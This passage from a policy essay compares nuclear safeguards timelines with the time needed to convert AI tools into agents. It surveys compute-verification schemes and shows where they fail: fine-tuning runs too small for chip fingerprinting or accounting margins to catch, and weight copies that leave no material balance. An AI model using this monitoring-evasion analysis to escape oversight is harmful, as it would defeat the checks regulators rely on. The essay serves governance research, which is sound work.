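For plutonium metal, *C* is at most ten days, so if inspectors detect the diversion after a month, governments have time left only if *S* is longer than about three weeks. If a camera detects it within the hour, governments still have at most ten days plus the time for assembly. More frequent inspections can reduce *D* to zero but cannot lengthen *C*. A rule on AI would have the same limit. If an owner can convert a tool in an afternoon, the regulator has only that afternoon to respond, even with an instant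 alarm.

This is why Cochran thought the one-month goal was both too long, because it exceeds the conversion time, and too short, because diplomacy needs much more time. He doubted that the IAEA's staff could report to the Board, and the Board to the United Nations Security Council, before the state had its weapon. He expected even the one-year goal for low enriched uranium to give too little warning. His solution was to make *C* longer by keeping states further from a bomb. He would have barred states without nuclear weapons from holding an SQ of separated plutonium or high enriched uranium, and from running enrichment plants or any but the smallest reprocessing facilities. Those small facilities would also have had to stop work on reprocessing. Many governments would see these limits as a breach of their right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV of the NPT.

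Cochran is right only if the state has prepared everything in advance, the diversion is the first sign anyone notices, and the response takes longer than the conversion. The record in Iran is mixed on the last condition. Grossi informed the Board and the Security Council about the Israeli attack on the day it began, so reporting can be quick. But an attack is public, whereas the IAEA would have to investigate a missing can of plutonium before reporting it.

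Decisions took far longer. When the Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, it cited failures to cooperate that went back to 2019. It did not refer the matter to the Security Council until September 2026, the first referral of Iran in 20 years. In between, Iran and the United States tried diplomacy, signing a memorandum on 17 June 2026 under which Iran might have diluted its enriched uranium with IAEA inspectors watching, but three weeks later President Trump declared it over, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). These delays probably overstate how long the Board would take to respond to a new diversion, because much of the dispute concerned old, undeclared material, but even a response ten times faster would have taken months.

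Governments can also act without the Security Council, as Israel and the United States did. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran accused Grossi of bias after the Board's finding and the strikes that followed. The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections from which other governments had learned where the uranium was. A state that expects an inspector's report to lead to military strikes has a reason to keep inspectors out.

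### Whether deterrence or earlier signs can make up the time

One reply to Cochran is that safeguards do not have to stop a bomb in time if they discourage states from trying to build one. Deterrence is part of the objective in paragraph 28, and a state may fear punishment even if it comes late. How much lateness matters can be worked out roughly. Let *G* be the value of a bomb to the state, *L* the cost of the punishment and *p* the chance of detection. If detection comes in time, the state loses the bomb and pays the penalty, so it is better off not trying when

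*L* > *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If detection comes too late, the state keeps the bomb, and the penalty has to exceed *G*/*p*, the bomb's value divided by the probability of detection. At the IAEA's "high" detection probability of 90%, the penalty has to exceed only a ninth of the bomb's value if detection is timely, but ten times that, or slightly more than the bomb's value, if it is late. At the "low" probability of 20%, the two figures are four and five times the bomb's value, so timeliness matters much less when inspectors will probably miss the diversion anyway.

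Late detection can therefore deter a state, but only if the state believes other governments will punish it severely. A state that thinks a finished bomb would protect it from punishment has a reason to hurry. Deterrence works best where evidence is hard to remove. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, gave the example of inspectors swabbing surfaces in enrichment plants. A plant that secretly makes high enriched uranium almost always releases a few particles of it, which laboratories can identify. He considered swabbing a significant deterrent to misusing a declared plant, though he also said inspectors could not detect a plant making more low enriched uranium than it declared.

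The other reply, which underlies State-level approaches, is that diversion may not be the first sign of a weapons program. If inspectors or intelligence agencies notice a state building a secret plant or developing the rest of the weapon, governments may have months or years to respond.

This depends on the earlier steps being visible. Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor space, and would release almost nothing into the air. Lyman notes that even the head of IAEA safeguards had conceded that the additional protocol would not guarantee finding every secret site. Governments do sometimes find them. Iran's plant at Fordow, built in secret for about 3,000 centrifuges, became public in 2009.

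The chance of finding a secret plant also depends on how long it has to run. Iran Watch assumes that each day carries some risk that an insider will talk or someone will make a mistake. If that risk is one in 500 a day, the chance of discovery during enrichment follows from Iran Watch's times for a plant of 3,132 centrifuges making fuel for five weapons.

| Starting material | Enrichment time | Chance of discovery |
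|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 496 days | 63% |
| Up to 5% | 153 days | 26% |
| Up to 60% | 15 days | 3% |

The daily risk is only an illustration and leaves out the months of construction, but it shows how much a state gains by doing most of the enrichment openly before it breaks any rule on diversion. Early signs give governments more time, but they are also easier for a state to explain away. Inspectors watched Iran build up its 60% stock for four years and reported it every quarter. Governments had plenty of warning but could not agree on what the buildup meant, because Iran denied wanting a bomb and the NPT sets no limit on enrichment.

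## How long it takes to turn an AI tool into an agent

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 provide enough data for a rough AI version of the IAEA's conversion table. Times in the table below run from when an owner begins to change a permitted tool to when the system can carry out multi-step tasks without further instructions. A fully prepared owner has all the equipment and has rehearsed the work, as the IAEA assumes. "Measured" entries come from reported results, and "inferred" entries are calculations or estimates based on such results. The larger hardware figures are in H100s, Nvidia chips that many AI data centres use.

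| Starting form | Steps | Time if unprepared | Time if fully prepared | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model and existing agent software | Install and connect them | About a day (measured once, by experts) | Minutes (inferred) | One gaming graphics card for a small model (measured) |
| Open-weight model and examples of agent behaviour | Fine-tune the model, then connect it to software | Unknown; days if the examples are public (inferred) | Under an hour to about a day (inferred) | About 15 to 70 H100s (inferred) |
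| Open-weight model and practice tasks | Reinforcement learning, then connect to software | Unknown | Days to weeks (inferred) | Tens of H100s (inferred) |
| System designed to be non-agentic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| No model | Train one from scratch, then convert it by one of the routes above | Unknown | 12–17 days for the training (inferred) | 10,000 H100s (inferred) |

The times cover added agency only. Removing a model's safety restrictions is separate work.

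### Joining a model to existing software

OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in early February 2025. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published an open version a day later. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) compares such systems on GAIA, a set of questions that can take several steps of reasoning and tool use to answer. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the open version scored higher than an earlier Microsoft agent's 46% but lower than OpenAI's 67%. OpenAI had trained its model specifically for web tasks, while Hugging Face used existing models. So a day's work on software alone produced a working agent, though a weaker one than OpenAI's.

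A beginner would need longer than Hugging Face's engineers to write the same program, but can download one instead. In July 2025 the developers of SWE-agent, a program that lets AI models do software engineering, released mini-SWE-agent, a much smaller version whose core is about 100 lines of Python. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported bugs from real software projects. A model's fix has to pass the project's own tests. With Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent fixed 65% of the bugs. Anthropic had reported 70% using its own unpublished scaffold.

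The developers had spent more than a year on the larger SWE-agent and did not expect a tiny program to do nearly as well. They explain that early models were trained mainly to chat, so they needed complicated software around them, whereas companies now train models for agentic coding. They report a score of 74% with a later model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. SWE-bench, the project that maintains the test, now uses mini-SWE-agent as the default environment for comparing models.

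If the developer has already trained a model to work as an agent, the owner of a "tool" built on it has to do little to turn the tool into an agent. A compressed 15 GB model takes 20 minutes to download over a 100-megabit connection, and an owner who can follow instructions could probably install a scaffold the same afternoon. An owner with both already on her computer only has to start them. A regulator could make the conversion take longer by forbidding developers to train permitted tools on agent behaviour, because owners would then have to do that training themselves.

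### Fine-tuning on examples

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a general model put straight into agent software may fail to use its tools or repeat the same actions endlessly. An owner can correct this by fine-tuning the model on records of another agent completing tasks.

Researchers started with a 72-billion-weight model that they had already trained to fix bugs by a fixed workflow. Software told the model to find the relevant file, then write the repair, then write a test. The model did not choose the order of the work, so by most definitions it was a tool. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 5,016 publicly available records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent. Afterwards it could choose its own steps, for up to 100 turns per bug.

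*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer examples. Four doctoral students worked with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 78 programming and research tasks, trying each one until they succeeded, and recorded everything the model did. The records averaged 42,400 tokens (words or parts of words). Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5 and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air on these records and tested both models on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks.

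The computing time for fine-tuning can be estimated from

*t* = 6 × *N* × *D* / (*G* × *R*),

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens in the examples, *G* the number of chips and *R* the operations each chip performs per second. An H100 manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. The 5,016 records come to about 403 million tokens, so one pass through them with 72 billion weights takes 435,000 seconds on one H100, or about 120 hours. The table gives the results, with chip time for a single pass. Training usually takes several passes.

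| Model | Examples | H100-hours per pass (inferred) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, with no training on bug fixing | 5,016 | 120 | Unknown | About 39% on SWE-bench Verified (inferred) |
| Kimi-Dev, 72 billion weights | 5,016 | 120 | 48.0% as a fixed workflow (measured) | 48.6% on SWE-bench Verified (measured) |
| GLM-4.5, 355 billion weights | 78 | 5 at most | 45.1% (measured) | 73.5% on AgencyBench (measured) |
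| GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion weights | 78 | 1.5 at most | 17.0% (measured) | 34.3% on AgencyBench (measured) |

The chips also need enough memory to train the model. Training normally takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, and an H100 has 80 GB, so a 72-billion-weight model needs about 15 chips and GLM-4.5 about 70. With 16 chips, one pass through the 5,016 records would take less than eight hours. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far fewer chips, though they may produce a weaker agent.

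The first row is the closest to a true conversion from tool to agent. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained the original Qwen model, which had none of their earlier training, on the same 5,016 records. It made 578 successful repairs over three attempts at each of the 500 bugs, a success rate of about 39%. By the same count, their own model managed about 48%. An owner who accepts the weaker agent can skip the earlier training, which included around 150 billion tokens of code, bug reports and related material. By the formula, training on that many tokens takes about 45,000 H100-hours, over 370 times as many as one pass through the agent records.

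The earlier training did reduce the number of agent examples needed. Yang and colleagues' model, using 100 of the records, matched the original Qwen model's best result with all 5,016. Training on 100 records takes about two and a half H100-hours per pass. But the earlier training also included some synthetic examples of agent behaviour, so the model was not purely a tool beforehand.

The conversion barely changed how many bugs the model could fix in a single attempt. The fixed workflow solved 48.0% and the agent 48.6%. The workflow reached 60.4% when it wrote 40 repairs and 40 tests and picked the repair that did best, so a rule that banned the agent and permitted the workflow would have banned the lower-scoring system in these tests. The agent needed fewer repeated attempts, however. It solved 74.0% of the bugs at least once in ten tries, while the workflow needed 30 tries to reach 73.8%.

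The results from Xiao and colleagues need more caution. GLM-4.5's developers had built it partly for agent work, and it already scored 45.1% before fine-tuning, so the 78 examples improved an existing agent. The paper's sample task, a board game built in five stages, closely matches one of the ten tasks in the benchmark. Xiao and colleagues also collected their examples with the same agent software they used for testing. On seven other tests run with that software, the model's average rose only from 42% to 46%. Without the software, the average hardly changed. The fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to handle particular tools and kinds of task.

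Xiao and colleagues also found that poorly chosen examples can make a model perform worse. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on three existing collections of agent records. With 10,000 records of coding work, its AgencyBench score rose slightly, to 47.8%. With 7,610 records of web browsing it fell to 36.7%, and with 260 records of another kind it fell to 29.2%. An owner might therefore need several attempts to find examples that work, which may take longer than the training.

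### Reinforcement learning and training from scratch

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and a program adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever led to success. This requires practice tasks that a computer can mark, but no records from another agent to imitate. According to Yang and colleagues, the training often becomes unstable when a task takes dozens of steps, because the model gets a single result at the end, which doesn't show which steps were responsible.

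They list DeepSWE, a 32-billion-weight agent trained by reinforcement learning, at 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Other researchers fine-tuned a model of the same size on the 5,016 records, and it scored 40.2%. The two ran in different agent software, so the small difference means little, and it is no evidence that an owner needs reinforcement learning to get a basic agent.

Their comparison gives no training time for DeepSWE, but it can be roughly estimated. Yang and colleagues used 1,024 bugs and ten attempts at each in their own reinforcement learning on a simpler task. If a model the size of DeepSWE were trained with the same numbers, and each attempt ran to 80,000 tokens, the average length of the agent records, one round would produce about 820 million tokens. Training on them would take about 110 H100-hours. Twenty rounds would take 2,200 H100-hours, or about a day and a half on 64 chips.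 Generating the attempts usually takes longer than training on them, so the whole process would probably take days or weeks.

Training a new model takes far more computing. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, list estimated training computation of 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, both open-weight models from Chinese companies. At the speed assumed above, that is 2.9 to 4.0 million H100-hours, or 12 to 17 days on 10,000 chips. A single H100 would need more than 300 years. These figures leave out failed runs and data preparation, and the trained model would still have to be turned into an agent by one of the shorter routes.

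Only this last route needs a data centre that outsiders would almost certainly notice. That route is also the least necessary, because anyone can download the two models used in the calculation.

### A system built to have no goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of permitted system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. They hope people could use it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely. To keep it non-agentic, they would train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world, or limit it to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen in an imagined situation.

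Nobody has measured how long such a system would take to convert. The proposed measures are meant to stop agency from emerging during training and to stop the system from influencing the world in subtler ways. They do less to stop an owner who wants to turn the system into an agent. If the system can accurately predict the results of actions, software could query it for the action that would best serve a goal, carry out that action, and repeat the process. In that case, conversion might take as little time as connecting any other model to a scaffold.

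The nearest evidence comes from the bug-fixing model. Yang and colleagues found that it performed worse as an agent just after its final round of workflow training than before that round, and they suggest that the training had fitted it too closely to the workflow's format. But after fine-tuning on 100 agent records, it performed as well as the original Qwen model did after fine-tuning on the whole set. The non-agentic training had therefore made the model much easier to convert into an agent.

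The comparison is imperfect because Yang and colleagues wanted the conversion to succeed and had included some agent examples beforehand, while Bengio and colleagues would design their system to resist it. They could also keep the weights private and only let users send questions. Users then could not fine-tune the system, and the company running it could watch for series of questions that look as if an agent sent them. A Scientist AI with published weights would have neither protection.

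### How much time preparation saves

The IAEA assumes that a state has already built any plant it needs, so its conversion times exclude the years that construction might take but still include the week or more needed to shape the metal. If we likewise assume that the owner of an AI model has already built a scaffold, turning the model into an agent can take almost no time. A scaffold that works with one model usually needs little change to work with another, so an owner who has tested one on a small permitted model can connect it to a larger model in minutes.

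A state that practises with a substitute metal still has to process the plutonium afterwards, but an owner who rehearses fine-tuning on the AI model she intends to use ends up with a finished agent, which she can store as a file and start whenever she likes. To separate rehearsal from conversion, a rule would have to treat the fine-tuned file as a violation, even if nobody had run it. If she rehearses on a smaller model, she still has to train the larger one, but her examples and settings are ready, so only the computing time remains. In the experiments above, that is between a few minutes and about a day.

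Preparation saves a smaller share of the time for reinforcement learning and training from scratch. The owner can have the practice tasks, data and code ready in advance, but the chips still have to do all the computation, just as centrifuges still have to enrich the uranium. Even with full preparation, training from scratch on 10,000 H100s takes about two weeks.

Once one person has converted a model and released the result, the conversion time for everybody else is the time it takes to download it. Yang and colleagues published their model, as did Xiao and colleagues. A 72-billion-weight model at the usual two bytes per weight is a 144 GB file, which takes a little over three hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Nuclear material has no equivalent, since each state has to convert its own.

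### What private hardware can run

In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models as capable as the world's best from six to twelve months before. They warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers tune small models to score well on particular tests more often than large ones.

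Yang and colleagues list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified when it runs as an agent. They list Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out a little over four months earlier, at 60.3%, though each company used its own agent software. gpt-oss-20b is small enough to run on a gaming computer, and it fixed more than half of the benchmark's bugs without a person directing each step.

A newer comparison, using Epoch AI's data, gives a lag of about ten months, which is within Somala and Emberson's range. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2026, scored 145 on Epoch's index of general capability. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 ten months earlier. The small model's score is uncertain, though, and could plausibly lie anywhere from 141 to 151.

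Users compress such models to fit them on small machines, storing each weight in about four bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of quality. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists models that a laptop with 128 GB of memory could run in May 2026. Qwen3.6 27B took up 15 GB and scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The largest model in the list's top five took up 81 GB and scored only one point more. A 15 GB model fits easily on an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory.

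The best open-weight models are much larger. Kimi-K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at four bits per weight, that is 1,400 GB, which needs 18 H100s. No gaming computer can hold it, but private hardware also includes servers that firms own, and three servers with eight H100s each would be enough.

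The relevant figure for owners with that much hardware is the lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Edwards and Emberson estimate that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to find when a closed model first matched or beat each open one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on computer security tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent estimates for two kinds of task.

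| Source | What it compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, for the model GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Narrow security tasks, for GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Longer security tasks, for GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
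| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |

The shorter estimates come from broad indexes built from public tests, which developers can practise for. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into almost eight. The post adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions sometimes work less well than the originals.

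Either way, unless the lag grows, an agent that only a few companies can run today will be able to run on a firm's own servers in less than a year, and perhaps on a gaming computer a few months later.

### From any agent to a dangerous one

A rule against all agents would cover a program that books dentist's appointments. Most people who want such a rule worry about agents that can do serious harm, which take longer than an afternoon to build. Besides a scaffold, these agents need a capable model that works reliably over long tasks, often in many copies.

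In some areas the model is already capable enough. Aiden Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release. In a wider range of security tests, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the slightly older GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

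Reliability depends heavily on the length of the task. The research group METR measures this with a "time horizon". In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

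2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is its 50% horizon. An agent with a horizon of four hours would then finish 77-minute tasks 80% of the time. It would reach 99% only on tasks of three and a half minutes. METR fits a different curve to its data, so the ratios for a real model will differ, but a weapon or a fraud that must work the first time clearly needs a much better agent than one that may fail half the time.

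An owner can make up for some unreliability by trying again. louismegatron, in a short post on LessWrong, calculates that Chinese open-weight models could often match the strongest American ones on METR's tasks if they simply ran twice. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Attempts by the same model are not independent, however. Yang and colleagues' agent solved 48.6% of bugs in one attempt but only 74.0% within ten, because it failed repeatedly on the same hard bugs. Independent attempts would have solved 99.9% within ten. The owner also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is hard without an automatic test. In the real world, a failed attempt may alert the victim.

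Longer tasks also widen the gap between open and closed models. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind closed models on narrow security tasks, but seven months behind on longer exercises. An owner who needs an agent for long tasks may have to wait three more months for a good enough model, or spend more on training. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect from training. After training on the same 5,016 agent records, the original Qwen model gained little from working on a bug beyond about 50 turns, while their own model kept making progress past 70.

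Making more copies of an agent adds little preparation time, because copying a file takes minutes, but every running copy needs computing power. Suppose a fraud requires 1,000 agents to work for an hour each, and each agent occupies one gaming card. Running them all at once would take 1,000 cards, which cost up to $2.5 million. One card could do the same work in 42 days, if the fraud does not have to be finished sooner. In practice several agents can share a card, which reduces the hardware or time needed, but the owner still has to trade one against the other.

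## What existing AI verification schemes count, and how fast they would notice

An inspector looking for conversions like these would need something to count, as the IAEA counts kilograms of plutonium. Plutonium works well because it is scarce, measurable and conserved, so if 8 kg leaves a store, the store holds 8 kg less. The inspector could count chips, training computation or copies of a model's weights, but none of these has all three properties.

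| Candidate | Scarce? | Countable? | Conserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Data-centre chips are; gaming cards much less so | Yes, by serial number | Yes, but a chip can change jobs without moving |
| Training computation | Yes, while large models need many chips | Only through records or measurements of what the chips did | Partly: chip-hours add up, but each one achieves more every year |
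| Copies of weights | No | Not reliably | No |

### Why weights allow no material balance

Most proposals count chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer this to tracking electricity, which has many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up so little space that finding them would require more intrusive searches. Each chip is in one place at a time, so inspectors can keep an inventory of chips much as they do of sealed cans. But the inventory shows only where each chip is. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium in this respect, because its owner can switch it from a lawful job to a banned one without changing the inventory.

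Training computation is closer to what a regulator cares about, and the number of chips limits it. A thousand chips supply 24,000 chip-hours a day, so an owner who can account for all of those hours has none left for banned work. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in three years. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, whereas the IAEA has kept its figure for plutonium at 8 kg for decades.

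Copies of weights would be the most direct thing to count, since no agent can run without one. But the IAEA's material balance, which would show plutonium missing from a store, does not work for them. Suppose a company starts the month with one weights file, and an employee copies it onto a portable drive. The records show no files arriving or leaving, and the original is still there at the end of the month, so the balance is

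1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a careful count by inspectors would find nothing missing. A company could log copies, but the log would list only those made through the logging system. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, concedes that people could copy a banned model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards.

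Developers who keep their weights private have a partial substitute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring the data centre closely. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. MIRI's *Summary* of their report, from March 2026, still describes monitoring every copy of a deployed model as a difficult challenge. The substitute doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone may already have the file.

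### Sampling chips for records of training

Shavit's proposal, on which several later ones draw, is the closest to IAEA practice. It covers large training runs on data-centre chips and has five steps:

1. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know how many each owner has.
2. Software built into each chip pauses it at random moments, about once every ten days. It copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and stores a short fingerprint of the copy.
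3. The owner keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the fingerprints.
5. The owner supplies the training record behind each fingerprint, and the inspectors test whether that training would have produced those weights.

Inspectors detect a violation if a fingerprint comes from a run that broke the rules, if the owner has no genuine record to match it, or if someone has tampered with the chip. Shavit would also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

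The number of chips to check in each monitoring period of *M* days is

*s* = (*M*/*T*) × ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*),

where *p* is the chance of detection that the inspectors want, *T* is the length of the training run in days and *q* is the chance that one check finds evidence. That chance is

*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − exp(−*fM*)).

Here *H* is the permitted amount of computation, *a* the number of operations a chip performs per day, *C* the number of chips the owner has, and *f* the number of fingerprints each chip stores per day. The first factor is the share of the owner's chips that the run must occupy. The second is the chance that a given chip has stored at least one fingerprint during the monitoring period.

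Suppose an owner has 1,000 H100s and the limit is 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations, the amount Google used to train its PaLM language model. By Shavit's figures, one H100 would take about 29,600 days to do this, so a year-long run needs 81 chips, or 8.1% of the stock. With a monitoring period of 30 days, each chip used in the run has a 95% chance of having stored a fingerprint. Checking one chip at random therefore finds evidence 7.7% of the time, and a 90% chance of detection requires 29 checks a year, or two or three a month.

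The chance of detection reaches 90% only after a full year. At this rate of checking, it is 17% after one month, 43% after three and 68% after six. If the owner finished the same run in 30 days, the run would need 988 of the 1,000 chips, and a single check would have a 94% chance of finding it. The scheme therefore detects faster runs sooner, which is what a regulator would want.

But a run is lawful until it passes the limit, so fingerprints taken before then can't prove a violation. Shavit's calculation applies to runs that go on to use at least twice the permitted amount. Inspectors could find such runs sooner by setting their own threshold at half the legal limit, but they would have to check about twice as many chips.

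Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to check chips worldwide. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year to find runs of 10²⁵ operations. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The same method fails for conversions. Fine-tuning a 72-billion-weight model on 5,016 agent records takes about 120 H100-hours per pass, or five chip-days. At one fingerprint per chip every ten days, the chips would store an average of half a fingerprint in total. The chance of storing at least one is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, so inspectors who checked every chip in the data centre would miss a single pass 61% of the time. Shavit states that his framework does not apply to small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing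 models.

### Accounting for everything a data centre does

In Shavit's scheme, inspectors look for traces of a banned run. Scher and Thiergart describe a broader check called compute accounting. Inspectors first locate the chips, using declarations, visits, cameras and chip makers' records, and exclude sites that could not support a large run. Each remaining data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. The data centre must then show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A mismatched result or a large number of unexplained hours triggers an investigation.

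This restores a kind of material balance, with chip-hours in place of kilograms. As at a large reprocessing plant, a small percentage error can hide a significant amount. A data centre with 1,000 H100s supplies 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If its accounts are accurate to 1%, the error that the IAEA expected for reprocessing in 2001, about 7,200 chip-hours could go unexplained, enough for 60 passes of the fine-tuning described above. Baker and colleagues also expect that small-scale use could fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors.

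Their own scheme is for activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months. They started from a framework used by the IAEA and arrived at four tasks:

- check that declared training and other work happened as the owner described it;
- check that the declared models, data and code obey the rules;
- check that known data centres are doing nothing undeclared;
- check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

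Six layers of evidence could support these tasks. Security features in the chips would record what they do, network devices would intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure power use and similar signals. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle carry out all four tasks, so each additional layer is a backup.

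A violator would exploit whichever verification task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting a violation at three tasks and 30% at the fourth, the system's overall chance of detection would be only about 30%. Three independent layers, each with a 30% chance at the weak task, would raise that to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Baker and colleagues think two of the layers, chip features and network devices, might verify small-scale use of an advanced model, provided the weights stay locked to monitored chips. They do not expect whistleblowers or interviews to be reliable for this, because so few people would need to know about it.

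To find data centres that nobody has declared, inspectors need evidence from elsewhere. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, grouped by how much cooperation they require:

- Governments can use five without the other state's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records.
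- Three require access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers.
- Two require agreed changes to the chips, which would report their location or notify the authorities of a banned use.

The trigger might be heat from an unexplained building, a surge in chip imports or a message from a chip. Import records could give a warning before a data centre starts work, and a chip's report could arrive at once. Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be "early and reliable", much as the drafters of the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan did in the 1940s. They define "early" as before a state gains a meaningful advantage from the banned work, a definition that doesn't set a number of days.

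*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concentrates on how a state could prove what its computers did without revealing its secrets. In the scheme it describes, chips or network equipment produce a short code that commits the owner to the exact data and program used. The owner later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, test whether the work obeyed the rules and release only the result. A mismatch or a failed test reveals the violation.

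| Proposal | What triggers detection | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A fingerprint from a banned run, a missing record or a damaged chip | Within 30 days of the run's end, with 90% probability |
| Wasil and colleagues | Signs of an undeclared data centre or banned training | Before the state gains a meaningful advantage; no number of days |
| Scher and Thiergart | Unexplained chip-hours, or a repeated job that gives a different result | The executive summary gives no detection time |
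| Baker and colleagues | A false declaration, a broken rule or undeclared use of chips | Depends on how often the parties choose to check |
| Harack and colleagues | A mismatched code or a failed test | After a delay that the states would negotiate |

Shavit's 30 days matches the IAEA's goal for plutonium, but he counts from the end of the training run, whereas the IAEA counts from the diversion. The later start matters because detection after a model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning", as Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article for War on the Rocks. He wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that escalate in steps.

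### The 16-chip threshold

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement with numerical limits. The United States and China would lead it, and it would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips there.

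In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a rule that a cluster also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training an advanced model on scattered, unregistered hardware.

The limits on chips and training are well matched. At the practical speed assumed earlier for an H100, 16 of them would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of one unregistered cluster could therefore do some training that needs approval, but could hardly complete a banned run.

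Conversions need far less. The table compares the agreement's limits with the earlier estimates for each route from tool to agent.

| Conversion | Hardware | Above 16 H100s or 1,280 GB? | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect a small open-weight model to a scaffold | One gaming card with 32 GB | No | None |
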